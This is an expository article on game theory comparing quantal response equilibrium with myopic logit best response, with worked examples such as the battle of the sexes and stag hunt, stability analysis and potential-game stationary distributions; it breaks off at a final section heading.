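# Quantal response equilibrium and myopic logit best response: what players must know, and where the two models differ

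## Two noisy ways of responding to other players

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) and myopic logit best response are game theory models of how people choose when their choices affect one another and they sometimes choose badly. Both use the logit choice rule, under which a player takes actions with higher payoffs more often but takes every action now and then. In a QRE each player responds to the probabilities of the others' actions, while under myopic logit best response each player responds to whatever the others did last. Economists mostly use QRE to explain behaviour in laboratory games. Researchers use the myopic model mainly to study how conventions and innovations spread through a population.

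### A game with two players

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and payoffs. A joint action lists the action each player takes in one round, and a payoff is the number that a joint action is worth to a player.

Suppose that Ann and Bob each want the other to give way. Each can yield or insist. If one insists and the other yields, the one who insists gets 6 and the one who yields gets 2. If both do the same thing, both get nothing. Game theorists know this as the battle of the sexes. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, their introduction to QRE, take these payoffs from a laboratory experiment. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell:

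| | Bob yields | Bob insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann yields** | 0, 0 | 2, 6 |
| **Ann insists** | 6, 2 | 0, 0 |

A best response is the action that pays a player most, given what the others do. If Bob insists, Ann's best response is to yield, which pays her 2 instead of 0. If Bob yields, her best response is to insist. In a Nash equilibrium, every player makes a best response to the others, so this game has two obvious equilibria, one where Ann insists and Bob yields, and one where Bob insists and Ann yields.

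Players can also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each available action. Against a mixed strategy, a player compares expected payoffs, which are averages over what the other player might do. If Bob yields with probability p, Ann expects 2(1 − p) from yielding and 6p from insisting. At p = 1/4 both equal 1.5, so she has no reason to prefer either. The same holds for Bob, so there is a third Nash equilibrium in which each yields a quarter of the time. It is the only equilibrium that treats the two players alike, which makes it the natural prediction for strangers who have no way to agree on who should yield.

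An odd feature of this equilibrium is that Ann's best response is to always yield if Bob yields with probability 0.24, but to always insist if he yields with probability 0.26. A difference in expected payoff of less than a tenth of a unit reverses her behaviour, and it is hard to believe that people are so sensitive.

### The logit choice rule

The logit choice rule replaces that jump with a smooth curve. Each action gets a probability proportional to exp(λ × its payoff):

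Pr(a) = exp(λ × payoff of a) ÷ the sum of exp(λ × payoff of b) over all available actions b

The precision λ measures how strongly choices respond to payoff differences. (Some authors write β instead, or use the inverse, η, which measures the amount of noise.) Suppose Ann is certain that Bob will insist, so yielding gives her 2 and insisting gives her 0. With λ = 0.4, the weight on yielding is exp(0.8), about 2.23, and the weight on insisting is exp(0) = 1, so she yields with probability 2.23/3.23, or about 0.69. With λ = 2, the probability rises to 0.98. At λ = 0 she chooses each action with probability 0.5, and as λ goes to infinity the rule approaches exact best response.

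The probabilities depend only on payoff differences, so payoffs of 102 and 100 would give the same 0.69. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ, so a value of λ is hard to interpret without knowing the payoffs' units. An older rule from the psychologist Luce makes probabilities proportional to payoffs. Goeree and colleagues point out that this rule cannot handle negative payoffs, and that adding a constant to every payoff changes all its probabilities.

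The logit rule began outside game theory. Thurstone, Luce and other psychologists studied how people judge which of two lights or sounds is more intense, and found that judgements became erratic when the two were close. The economist Daniel McFadden turned this work into a statistical tool for choices among separate options. His working paper *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972) became the usual reference for the rule after it was published in 1974. McFadden recalls in Access Magazine that he applied the method in 1971 to how people in Pittsburgh travelled.

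A commuter choosing between bus and car can take the payoffs as given, but Ann's payoffs depend on what Bob does. To apply the logit rule to a game, we therefore have to specify which behaviour of the other players to use to calculate each player's payoffs, and the two models differ in this choice.

### The two definitions

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, put the others' choice probabilities into the payoffs. Their players choose noisily, assume that everyone else does so as well, and are right about how noisily. A QRE is a set of mixed strategies, one for each player i, such that for every action a

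pᵢ(a) is proportional to exp(λ × expected payoff of a against the others' mixed strategies).

McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such a set always exists. Their definition also allows other noise distributions, but "QRE" usually refers to the logit version, which Osawa (2026), in *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, calls "by far the most common formulation of QRE".

The probabilities appear on both sides of the condition, so one has to solve for them, and trial and error works well enough. For example, let λ = 0.4 and suppose Ann and Bob yield with the same probability. If it is 1/4, as in the Nash equilibrium, both actions have equal expected payoffs, so under the logit rule Ann would yield half the time, which is more than 1/4. If it is 1/2, yielding is worth 1 and insisting 3, and the rule gives 0.31, which is below 1/2. If it is 0.39, yielding is worth 1.22 and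 insisting 2.34, and the rule also gives 0.39, so the condition is satisfied.

The myopic model is slightly older. Lawrence Blume's *The statistical mechanics of strategic interaction* (1993) appeared in *Games and Economic Behavior* two years before McKelvey and Palfrey's article came out in the same journal. Its players occupy the points of a grid and play only against their neighbours. Each has a kind of alarm clock that goes off at random moments, as Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, a noiseless sequel, describes the set-up. When the alarm rings, the player looks at what the neighbours are doing right now and chooses again. In the original model that choice follows the logit rule. Stripped of the grid, the definition is that

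the probability that player i chooses a next is proportional to exp(λ × payoff of a against the others' last actions).

Actions before those last ones don't affect the player's choice, and neither do the player's expectations about what the others will do next. The player's own current action doesn't enter the formula either, as Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2010) observe in *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics*.

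With λ = 0.4 again, Ann's probability of yielding now has only two possible values. If Bob has just insisted, she yields with probability 0.69, as computed above. If he has just yielded, her payoffs are 0 for yielding and 6 for insisting, so she yields with probability 0.08. Her probability of yielding is never close to 0.39.

### Averaging payoffs or averaging responses

Bob sometimes yields and sometimes insists, but the average of Ann's responses to the two does not, in general, equal what QRE predicts.

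Suppose Bob yields with probability 0.39 in every round, whatever Ann does. If Ann is a QRE player, she works out her expected payoffs against that 0.39, applies the logit rule once, and yields with probability 0.39. If she is myopic, she yields with probability 0.08 after Bob yields and 0.69 after he insists, so her long-run frequency of yielding is 0.39 × 0.08 + 0.61 × 0.69, or about 0.45. Bob's behaviour, the payoffs and λ are the same in both calculations, and only the order of two operations differs. QRE averages payoffs over the other player's actions and then applies the logit rule, whereas the myopic model applies the rule to each observed action, and its long-run frequencies average the responses. The order affects the result because the logit rule is nonlinear.

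Osawa writes down both operations for a large population. Under the ordinary logit rule, each person responds to average payoffs against the whole population. Under the alternative, each person observes k randomly drawn actions and responds to those, and the formula averages these responses over all possible samples. With k = 1, this is an average of responses to single actions, as in the myopic model. As k grows, the samples come to resemble the population and the two formulas converge.

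If Bob is myopic as well, his frequency of yielding shifts too. The players' common long-run frequency m must satisfy m = 0.08m + 0.69(1 − m), which gives 0.43, against 0.39 for QRE. An experimenter could easily miss this modest gap, but it widens as play becomes more precise. For very large λ, the QRE that treats both players alike approaches the Nash value of 0.25, while the myopic frequency approaches one half because each player almost always does the opposite of what the other did last.

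### A condition and a process

The definitions also describe different kinds of things. QRE is a condition on probabilities that a set of mixed strategies either meets or fails. It has no rounds or starting point, and it doesn't specify how players might arrive at those strategies.

Myopic logit best response is a process in time. It needs an initial joint action and a revision protocol, which is a rule for who may change action in a given round. The protocol may let everyone revise at once, have players take turns, or draw one player at random. At any finite λ every action keeps a positive probability, so the process never settles on a joint action. But the share of time it spends at each joint action converges to a stationary distribution, which is the distribution to compare with a QRE.

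Some dynamic processes also lead to QRE, so dynamics alone do not distinguish the two models. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2004), in *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium*, study players who choose a number from a range, such as a price or an effort level, and keep adjusting it towards higher expected payoff with some random error. The steady state of that process is a logit QRE because the players react to the distribution of the others' decisions "rather than to the actions themselves". Anderson and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that most laboratory experiments match subjects with a new partner each round. The last partner's action is therefore a poor guide to the next one's, and experienced subjects should learn to respond to the average. They concede that reacting to current actions might be the relevant assumption when the same people play one another repeatedly.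 That seems right, and it means there is no reason to treat either model as correct for all settings.

### What "logit equilibrium" means

The term "logit equilibrium" can mean two different things. In economics, it usually means the logit form of QRE, which is how Anderson and colleagues and Osawa use it. In some computer science papers, it means the stationary distribution of the myopic process. Auletta and colleagues proposed that distribution as a solution concept for the case in which one player drawn at random revises at each step. Ferraioli and Ventre (2012), in *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games*, and Ferraioli (2013), in *Logit Dynamics*, call it the logit equilibrium.

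For Ann and Bob at λ = 0.4, the two meanings give these probabilities for each joint action:

| Joint action | Logit QRE | Stationary distribution, one random player revising |
|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Ann yields, Bob insists | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Ann insists, Bob yields | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Both insist | 0.37 | 0.18 |

Players avoid a clash slightly less than half the time under QRE and 79% of the time under the myopic process, although each player yields almost as often under QRE (0.39) as under the myopic process (0.43). The clash rates differ because Ann and Bob randomise independently in a QRE, whereas in the myopic process each has reacted to what the other is doing. In the last column, Bob insists in 0.57 of all rounds, and in 0.39 of all rounds he insists and Ann yields. She therefore yields in 0.39/0.57 of the rounds in which he insists, which is her logit response of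 0.69.

Zhuang, Di and Wu (2018), in *Stability of Mixed-Strategy-Based Iterative Logit Quantal Response Dynamics in Game Theory*, print the two formulas one after the other and warn that their resemblance is misleading. They computed the stationary distribution for a two-player game in which both earn 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise, and found that the players' actions are correlated unless λ is extremely small. *Discrete Games in Endogenous Networks* (2017) similarly concludes that when people form social ties and choose actions in sequence, no set of mixed strategies in the corresponding one-shot game can produce the stationary distribution.

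Ferraioli and Ventre state that every game has exactly one logit equilibrium, which is correct for the stationary distribution but false if "logit equilibrium" is read as QRE. Zhuang and colleagues find three QREs, once λ is high enough, in a game where both players get 1 for matching on one action and 5 for matching on the other.

Related terms are also used for more than one model. "Logit dynamics" is the myopic process in the computer science papers, but Osawa uses it for a differential equation that tracks the shares of a large population and whose rest points are logit QREs. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) applies "logit-response dynamics" to a procedure that repeatedly feeds mixed strategies back into the logit rule, without using observed actions, while Zhuang and colleagues use nearly the same phrase for the process in which players respond to actions. *Metastability of Logit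 Dynamics for Coordination Games* (2011) also calls Blume's process the "log-linear model". The safest way to tell the models apart is to check the payoff inside the exponential. If it is an expectation over the others' mixed strategies, the model is QRE or a process built on it; if it is the payoff against one particular joint action, the model is the myopic one.

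## The case for quantal response equilibrium

Nash equilibrium assumes that players are right about how others behave and best respond to that behaviour. QRE keeps the first assumption but drops the second. Its defenders argue that the second is the right one to drop because people plainly make mistakes, and that most of what makes Nash equilibrium useful does not depend on it.

### From uniform play to Nash equilibrium

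Every finite game has a QRE. In Ann and Bob's game, if each expects the other to yield with probability p, the logit response is the probability that each then yields. This response changes smoothly with p, and is above p when p is 0 and below p when p is 1, so the two must be equal somewhere in between. That point is a QRE. For games with more players and actions, McKelvey and Palfrey's proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which a continuous function from the set of mixed strategies into itself maps at least one point to itself. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) extends the argument to many response rules besides the logit.

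At λ = 0, the only QRE is the one in which every player chooses all actions equally often. While λ stays small, applying the rule to two different guesses brings them closer together, so there is only one QRE. As λ rises, this solution traces a smooth curve called the principal branch. Other curves can appear at higher λ. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, restate McKelvey and Palfrey's result that the number of QREs at any given λ is odd, except in special cases. They infer that each extra curve joins two Nash equilibria and turns back at some finite λ.

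McKelvey and Palfrey proved that in almost every game, the principal branch of QRE, which starts at λ = 0, selects a unique Nash equilibrium. In the coordination game of Zhuang and colleagues, matching pays 5 on one action and 1 on the other. With payoffs divided by 5, the game has a single QRE until λ reaches about 22, when a second curve appears that joins the inferior matching equilibrium to the mixed one. The principal branch therefore leads to the better matching equilibrium. Researchers still use the branch to select equilibria, and *Selecting Normal-Form Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Hou, 2026) adapts it to games with sequential moves.

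Ann and Bob's game is a special case because it is exactly symmetric. Its principal branch leads to the mixed equilibrium in which each yields a quarter of the time, and two more QREs split off from it at λ ≈ 0.53. At λ = 1, each yields with probability 0.34 in the symmetric QRE. In a second, Ann yields with probability 0.88 and Bob with probability 0.01, and the third swaps their roles. Even a game with only one Nash equilibrium can have several QREs at intermediate λ, as *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023) shows for some prisoner's dilemmas.

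The limits are Nash equilibria because players in the limit take only best responses. Suppose that in the limit action a pays a player more than action b by an amount d. Close to the limit the gap is still at least d/2, so the player takes b at most exp(−λd/2) times as often as a. That factor goes to zero as λ grows, so the probability of b is zero in the limit.

Some Nash equilibria are not limits of QREs. If two players each earn 1 when both choose A and nothing otherwise, then both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, since neither gains by switching alone. But A is better if there is any chance the other player chooses it, so in every QRE each player chooses A more than half the time. A little noise therefore removes this fragile equilibrium, which seems a point in the model's favour.

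At intermediate λ, a QRE can also lie far from any Nash equilibrium. In the traveller's dilemma, two people each claim a sum of money. Both receive the lower of the two claims, but the person who made it also gets a bonus and the other pays a penalty. Each wants to undercut the other slightly, so in the only Nash equilibrium both make the lowest claim allowed. Goeree and colleagues point out that for some payoffs the logit QRE puts almost all the probability at the top of the range. When others sometimes claim a lot by mistake, claiming a lot costs a player less, so players do it more often, which reduces the cost further.

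### Two readings of the noise

The noise in a QRE can represent mistakes. Players misjudge expected payoffs, perhaps because working them out takes effort, and they are most likely to rank two actions wrongly when the payoffs are close. Alternatively, players make no mistakes but have private reasons that the model leaves out. For example, Ann may feel generous or hate giving way, and Bob knows only how likely each mood is.

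Suppose a random shock is added to the expected payoff of each action, and the player chooses the action with the highest total. If the shocks are independent draws from one extreme-value distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choice probabilities are exactly logit. *A Statistical Theory of Equilibrium in Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1996) showed that a QRE is equivalent to an equilibrium of a game with private information, in which each player knows their own shocks and makes an exact best response. Economists can therefore use the model without giving up rational choice. Harsanyi had used private shocks in 1973 to justify mixed strategies, but he let them shrink to nothing, whereas in a QRE they stay large enough to affect behaviour.

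If the noise is error, practice should reduce it, but if it reflects private tastes, it need not fade. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* recounts McKelvey and Palfrey's argument, from their original article, that players who repeatedly see what their actions earn should estimate expected payoffs more precisely, so λ should rise. Bland and Turocy note that when McKelvey and Palfrey fitted QRE to a matching-pennies experiment, the best fit for one block of rounds was Nash equilibrium. A λ that rises over the rounds of an experiment is thus some evidence that the noise is error.

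### Why beliefs should match behaviour

Suppose Bob yields 39% of the time but Ann believes he yields 20% of the time. If they play often enough, she will notice that he yields about twice as often as she expected and revise her belief. Once her belief matches his average behaviour, she has nothing more to learn about it. This is the main reason Goeree and colleagues give, in their 2018 introduction, for treating a QRE as a resting point. A theorist who assumes that players stay systematically wrong about one another has to explain why nobody notices. The theorist also has to specify which mistaken beliefs the players hold, which gives extra freedom to fit data.

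The same assumption lets QRE predict behavior in a game that people play only once, using only the payoffs and a value of λ. Even without λ, the model gives a range. In a symmetric QRE, Ann and Bob must each yield between 25% and 50% of the time. If each yielded less than 25% of the time, yielding would have the higher expected payoff, so each would yield more than half the time, which is a contradiction. If each yielded more than half the time, insisting would have the higher expected payoff, so each would yield less than half the time, which is also a contradiction. By similar reasoning, QRE allows any cooperation rate below one half in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which is a weak prediction.

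These two arguments are in some tension, because the first is about experienced players, while people who face a game once have had no chance to learn how often the others err. For their beliefs to be right, they would have to understand how people like themselves choose or have played similar games before, which is a much stronger assumption. Goeree and colleagues also concede that a λ estimated in one experiment may not predict well in another with different subjects and payments. So the forecast for a new one-shot game is often a range, or a point that depends on a λ taken from another experiment.

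### The objection that QRE can fit anything

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, questioned whether a good fit is informative. Their paper, published in the American Economic Review in 2008, concerns QRE in its general form, where the shocks need not follow the logit distribution. They proved that if the shocks are required only to be independent across actions, or only to be identically distributed, then any choice frequencies in which every action occurs are a QRE of any finite game.

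Goeree and colleagues illustrate the trick with a single decision. Suppose option 1 pays 1 and option 2 pays 2, but someone picks option 1 90% of the time. This can happen if option 2 has no shock and option 1 has a shock of +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. The shock averages zero, as the definition requires, but usually raises option 1's payoff to 3. Requiring the two shocks to have identical distributions doesn't rule this out if they can be correlated. Let both be uniform between 0 and 20, with option 1's shock equal to option 2's plus 2, minus 20 whenever the sum would exceed 20. Option 1 is again chosen 90% of the time.

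The argument for one decision extends to a game because the observed frequencies of the other players fix each player's expected payoffs, so a theorist can tailor the shocks to each player separately. Each player's frequencies are then a noisy response to the other players' frequencies, so together they form a QRE.

A close fit in one game is therefore evidence for QRE only together with an assumption about the shocks. Haile and colleagues did not present this as a criticism of QRE itself, and they accepted that the logit version restricts behaviour. In games with many actions, logit QREs lie on curves that miss almost all possible outcomes, though the restriction can be weak in a symmetric game with two actions. They recommended comparing behaviour across related games under a fixed assumption about how the shocks vary between them.

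Goeree and colleagues, replying to a 2004 draft, moved the assumptions from the shocks to the behaviour. They defined a regular QRE as one whose response rule meets four conditions:

- Interiority: every action has positive probability.
- Continuity: choice probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs.
- Responsiveness: if an action's expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, its probability rises.
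- Monotonicity: an action with a higher expected payoff is more likely than one with a lower expected payoff.

The conditions involve no particular formula, but they have consequences in a game like this one, a lopsided version of matching pennies:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 9, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Down** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

If the column player chooses Left with probability p, the row player expects 10p − 1 from Up and 1 − 2p from Down, so Up is better when p exceeds 1/6. Left is better for the column player when the row player chooses Up less than half the time. If p were below 1/6, monotonicity would imply that the row player chooses Up less than half the time, and therefore that the column player chooses Left more than half the time, a contradiction. So p is at least 1/6. The row player therefore chooses Up at least half the time, which means p is at most 1/2. Regular QREs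 fill the resulting rectangle, which covers one sixth of all possible outcomes.

Responsiveness also predicts how choices change with payoffs. If the row player's prize rises above 9, the row player must choose Up more often and the column player must choose Left less often. In Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses Up half the time whatever the prize, because that probability depends only on the column player's payoffs. Goeree and colleagues note that laboratory subjects do respond to their own prizes.

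This answers the charge that QRE is empty, but only by adding assumptions, as Haile and colleagues said one must. Whether the assumptions are reasonable depends partly on how one interprets the noise. Goeree and colleagues prove that regularity holds if the shocks are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them between actions leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Interchangeability is plausible for calculation errors when the actions are equally hard to evaluate, but less obviously so for private tastes, which may vary a lot for one action and hardly at all for another. In one of their examples, three options pay 1, 2 and 3, and the shocks are independent and normal, with a variance of 10 for the worst option and 0.01 for the other two. The player then picks the worst option about a quarter of the time and the middle one almost never, which violates monotonicity. Goeree and colleagues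 knew of no systematic evidence that people behave this way.

Regularity also allows a wide range of predictions. Any point inside the rectangle is a logit QRE if the two players can have different values of λ, whereas a single λ for both reduces the rectangle to a curve. Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, add symmetry conditions across players and actions, which narrow the predictions of regular QRE without requiring the logit formula.

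### How players could reach a QRE

Players could reach a QRE through repeated logit response in mixed strategies. At each step, each player computes expected payoffs from the other's current probabilities and applies the logit rule to get their own probabilities for the next step. The probabilities stop changing only at a QRE. With λ = 0.4, Ann and Bob's probability of yielding starts at 0.5, moves to 0.31, 0.45, 0.34 and 0.43, and converges to 0.39.

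Real players see actions, not probabilities, so this is an odd description of learning. Zhuang and colleagues, who study the process with players updating in turn, regard its steps as fictitious and care only whether its end points predict behaviour. For a generalised form of QRE, Shukla, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) propose a more realistic procedure in which players learn independently from noisy estimates based on repeated play. They show that it is "no-regret", meaning that a player's average payoff eventually comes close to that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. In general, though, this guarantee doesn't imply that play settles down.

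Repeated logit response doesn't always settle down either. In a game with two players and two actions, let p and q be the players' probabilities of taking their first actions at a QRE. Let D₁ be the amount by which the first player's advantage from the first action changes when the other player switches from the second action to the first, and define D₂ in the same way for the second player. The slope of the logit curve is λp(1 − p), so a small error e in q shifts the first player's response by λD₁p(1 − p)e. The second player's response multiplies the error again, by λD₂q(1 − q). The error dies out, and the QRE is stable, if

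λ² × |D₁D₂| × p(1 − p) × q(1 − q) < 1.

Near a pure equilibrium in which each action is strictly best, p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) shrink exponentially as λ rises, so the condition holds when λ is high. Near a mixed equilibrium, these products stay well above zero, so the left-hand side eventually exceeds 1. For Ann and Bob, D₁ and D₂ are both −8, and the symmetric QRE becomes unstable at λ = 0.53, the same value at which the other two QREs appear.

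Zhuang and colleagues also examine a tennis game. One player hits the ball down the line or crosscourt, and the opponent guesses which side to cover:

| | Covers the line | Covers crosscourt |
|---|---|---|
| **Hits down the line** | 5, 5 | 8, 2 |
| **Hits crosscourt** | 9, 1 | 2, 8 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, the hitter goes down the line with probability 0.7 and the opponent covers the line with probability 0.6. Each λ has one QRE, which approaches those values as λ grows. Zhuang and colleagues divide each player's payoffs by that player's maximum, so D₁ = −10/9 and D₂ = 10/8. They find that the process converges only up to a λ of about 3.7 (solving the stability condition directly gives 3.6). The QRE probabilities at that point are roughly 0.65 and 0.44, well short of Nash equilibrium. At higher values of λ, the QRE still exists, but the players' probabilities keep oscillating and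 never reach it.

If only stable QREs count, QRE can fit data worse than Nash equilibrium. When λ can take any value, the curve of QREs ends at a Nash equilibrium, so some QRE on it always fits at least as well as that equilibrium. The stable part of the curve can stop before reaching it. Zhuang and colleagues tested stable QREs on ten constant-sum games from an experiment by Erev and colleagues, in which nine fixed pairs played each game 500 times. In five games, average behaviour lay in the region of stable QREs. In one of these, the two players took their first actions 58% and 22% of the time, while Nash equilibrium predicts 23% and 13%. In three other games, average behaviour lay outside the region but closer to stable QREs than to Nash equilibrium, and in the remaining two it was closer to Nash equilibrium.

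The eight-to-two result is weaker than it sounds. Even the stable QREs form a stretch of curve along which λ can vary, while each game's Nash equilibrium is a single point. Zhuang and colleagues report no statistical test and call the comparison preliminary. Many theories that predict behaviour closer to 50–50 would also have beaten Nash equilibrium in some of these games.

### Stability as a limit on precision

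Olivier Compte's *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023, revised 2025) uses instability to explain how precise players become. Compte agrees that experience should raise precision, but only while the other players' behaviour stays stable. Once play starts to swing, past payoffs become a poor guide to future ones and players' estimates stop improving. The model therefore starts with precision λ = 0, raises λ in small steps, and lets repeated logit response settle after each step. When it no longer settles, λ has reached its limit, and the QRE at that point is the prediction.

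This leaves no λ to fit, and rescaling all the payoffs doesn't change the predicted behaviour. It also implies that λ should differ between games, so Compte sees no reason to estimate a single value for a set of them. For Ann and Bob, the procedure stops at λ = 0.53, where each yields with probability 0.37. Goeree and colleagues report the same frequency of yielding in the experiment that supplied the payoffs, although one match is weak evidence.

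Players can also fail to reach a pure Nash equilibrium. In one of Compte's examples, three actions beat one another as in rock–paper–scissors, and the only pure equilibrium is for both players to take a fourth action, which pays each of them 1. Whether the process leads there depends on the payoff to action 1 against action 4. If it is 0.49, the process leads all the way to the equilibrium. If it is 0.7, the process becomes unstable when the players' precision λ reaches 2.62, where they take the fourth action only 34% of the time, and doesn't become stable again until λ = 7.24. Players whose precision grows gradually would get stuck at λ = 2.62.

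The gap is wider in a version of the centipede game where a sum of money grows until one of two players exits and takes the larger share. Each player wants to exit just before the other, so in theory the exit moves back towards the start. With 100 possible exit dates and a 70% share for whoever exits first, Compte finds that the process is stable up to λ = 0.3, where the most profitable exit date is 42. It then cycles until λ reaches about 30. At λ = 10, for example, the most profitable date falls from 60 to 3 and then jumps back to 60.

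Compte acknowledges that slower adjustment would generally raise these limits and bring the predictions closer to Nash equilibrium. If both tennis players move only a tenth of the way from their current probabilities towards the logit response at each step, the left-hand side of the stability condition can reach 19, instead of 1, before the QRE becomes unstable. The critical precision then rises from 3.6 to about 16, where the QRE is 0.71 and 0.55, close to the Nash values of 0.7 and 0.6. The limit on precision in such a game therefore depends heavily on how quickly players are assumed to adjust. Slower adjustment would not make the symmetric QRE stable in Ann and Bob's game, because above λ = 0.53 any small difference between the two players grows, however slowly they adjust.

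## The case for myopic logit best response

Myopic logit best response describes how players adjust, which QRE leaves out. It gives a probability for every possible next joint action, so it predicts how often Ann gives way after Bob has insisted, how long a habit lasts and what ends it. Experimenters can test these predictions round by round as well as on averages.

Players in this model need to know little. Ann needs no theory of how Bob thinks, and the two cannot hold conflicting beliefs because the model contains no beliefs. According to *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* (2017), a paper on engineered systems, logit response essentially requires knowing the current actions of all the other players and the player's own payoff function.

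Myopic logit best response also avoids the need to choose between equilibria. Ann and Bob's game has three QREs at λ = 1, and a theorist has to pick one. The myopic process has exactly one stationary distribution in every finite game at every finite λ. Ferraioli contrasts this with pure Nash equilibria, since some games have none and others have several.

### A Markov chain for Ann and Bob

A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. Here the state is the joint action. Let λ = 0.4, and suppose a coin toss in each round decides which of the two players may revise their action.

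Start with both insisting. The coin picks Ann half the time. Bob is insisting, so she yields with probability 0.69, and the chance of moving to "Ann yields, Bob insists" is 0.5 × 0.69, or about 0.34. The chance that Bob gives way is the same. In the remaining 0.31 of cases, whoever revises insists again and nothing changes. They cannot both yield in the next round, since only one of them can move. The same calculation from the other starting points gives the full set of probabilities, where each row is a current joint action and each column a next one:

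| | Both yield | Ann yields, Bob insists | Ann insists, Bob yields | Both insist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both yield** | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0 |
| **Ann yields, Bob insists** | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 |
| **Ann insists, Bob yields** | 0.04 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| **Both insist** | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

Once one player yields and the other insists, they do the same in the next round with probability 0.80, so the pattern lasts about five rounds on average. It usually ends when the yielding player insists.

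Applying the table repeatedly gives the probabilities for later rounds. If both players insist at the start, the chance that both are insisting is 0.31 after one round, 0.20 after two and 0.18 after three. It then stays at about 0.18, which is the stationary share of rounds in which both insist.

### Why there is only one long-run distribution

The table depends on the revision protocol. If everyone revises at once, any joint action can follow any other, and its probability is the product of the players' logit probabilities. If Ann and Bob have both just insisted, they both yield next with probability 0.69 × 0.69 = 0.48. If they take turns, the next joint action depends on whose turn it is, so it is simplest to treat a full cycle of turns as one step.

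Under all three protocols, the process has only one stationary distribution. The logit rule gives every action some probability, so with n players the process can get from any joint action to any other in n rounds. Suppose two copies of the game start from different joint actions. In every block of n rounds, there is at least some fixed positive chance c that they arrive at the same joint action. From then on, we can let them share their random draws, so they stay together. The chance that they are still apart after k blocks is at most (1 − c)ᵏ, which goes to zero, so the effect of the starting point disappears. Two different stationary distributions would contradict this, because a copy started from each would keep its own distribution forever.

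The argument requires a finite λ. If players always make exact best responses and revise one at a time, they never leave "Ann yields, Bob insists" once they reach it, so their long-run behaviour depends on how they began.

### The formula for potential games

In most games, one has to compute the stationary distribution numerically, but potential games have a formula for it. A game is a potential game if there is a function Φ of the joint action such that, whenever one player alone changes action, that player's payoff and Φ change by the same amount.

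For Ann and Bob, let Φ be 0 when both yield. If either switches to insisting, that player gains 6, so Φ is 6 when exactly one insists. If the other player then insists too, the second player loses 2, so Φ is 4 when both insist, whoever switched first. In matching pennies, one player always gains by switching, so a sequence of gains leads back to where it started. No such function exists for that game, because it would have to rise at every step and still return to its starting value.

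The formula follows from a condition called detailed balance. Write π(x) for the share of time at joint action x. The condition is that the process moves from x to y as often as it moves back:

π(x) × Pr(x to y) = π(y) × Pr(y to x)

If this holds for every pair, each joint action gains as much probability as it loses in every round, so π is stationary. Now suppose that one random player revises in each round, and that x and y differ only in player i's action. Then

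Pr(x to y) = (1/n) × exp(λ × i's payoff at y) ÷ S,

where S is the sum of exp(λ × payoff) over all of i's actions, with the others' actions held fixed. The move back has the same 1/n and the same S, because the others do the same thing at x and y. These cancel, which leaves

π(y)/π(x) = exp(λ × [i's payoff at y − i's payoff at x]) = exp(λ × [Φ(y) − Φ(x)]).

The last step is the definition of a potential. Shares proportional to exp(λ × Φ) satisfy this for every such pair. If x and y differ in more than one player's action, the process cannot move between them in a single round, so both sides of the condition are zero. There is only one stationary distribution, so this must be it:

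π(x) = exp(λ × Φ(x)) ÷ the sum of exp(λ × Φ) over all joint actions.

For Ann and Bob at λ = 0.4, the weights are exp(0) = 1 when both yield, exp(2.4) ≈ 11 for each of the two outcomes where exactly one insists, and exp(1.6) ≈ 5 when both insist. Dividing each weight by the total, 28, gives probabilities of 0.04, 0.39, 0.39 and 0.18. The formula also holds if players take turns, since each player's revision on its own leaves π unchanged.

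Physicists call π the Gibbs measure. The same process describes magnets that tend to line up with their neighbours, with λ as inverse temperature, which is why Blume's title includes "statistical mechanics".

### What the process selects

As λ grows, the process spends nearly all its time where Φ is highest. If Φ is d below its maximum at x, the process spends exp(−λd) times as long at x as at a maximiser, and this factor goes to zero. Exactly one of Ann and Bob insists 79% of the time at λ = 0.4 and 99% at λ = 2. The potential is the same whichever one insists, so in the long run each gets their way equally often.

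In other games, the potential does choose between equilibria. Consider two hunters who can each go after a stag, which takes both of them, or a hare, which either can catch alone:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **Hare** | 4, 0 | 4, 4 |

Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria. A hunter who switches to hare while the other hunts stag loses only 1, but one who switches to stag while the other hunts hare loses 4. The potential is therefore 1 at the stag equilibrium, 4 at the hare equilibrium and 0 elsewhere. At λ = 2, both hunt hare 99.7% of the time, although both would earn more if they hunted stag together. Hare is the risk-dominant action, meaning the better choice for a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action. As *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* recounts, Blume showed that the risk-dominant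 equilibrium prevails in the long run in all coordination games with two players and two actions. Blume later found that, even without noise, a random order of revision can be enough to bring a large population of neighbours to the risk-dominant action.

### When selection fails

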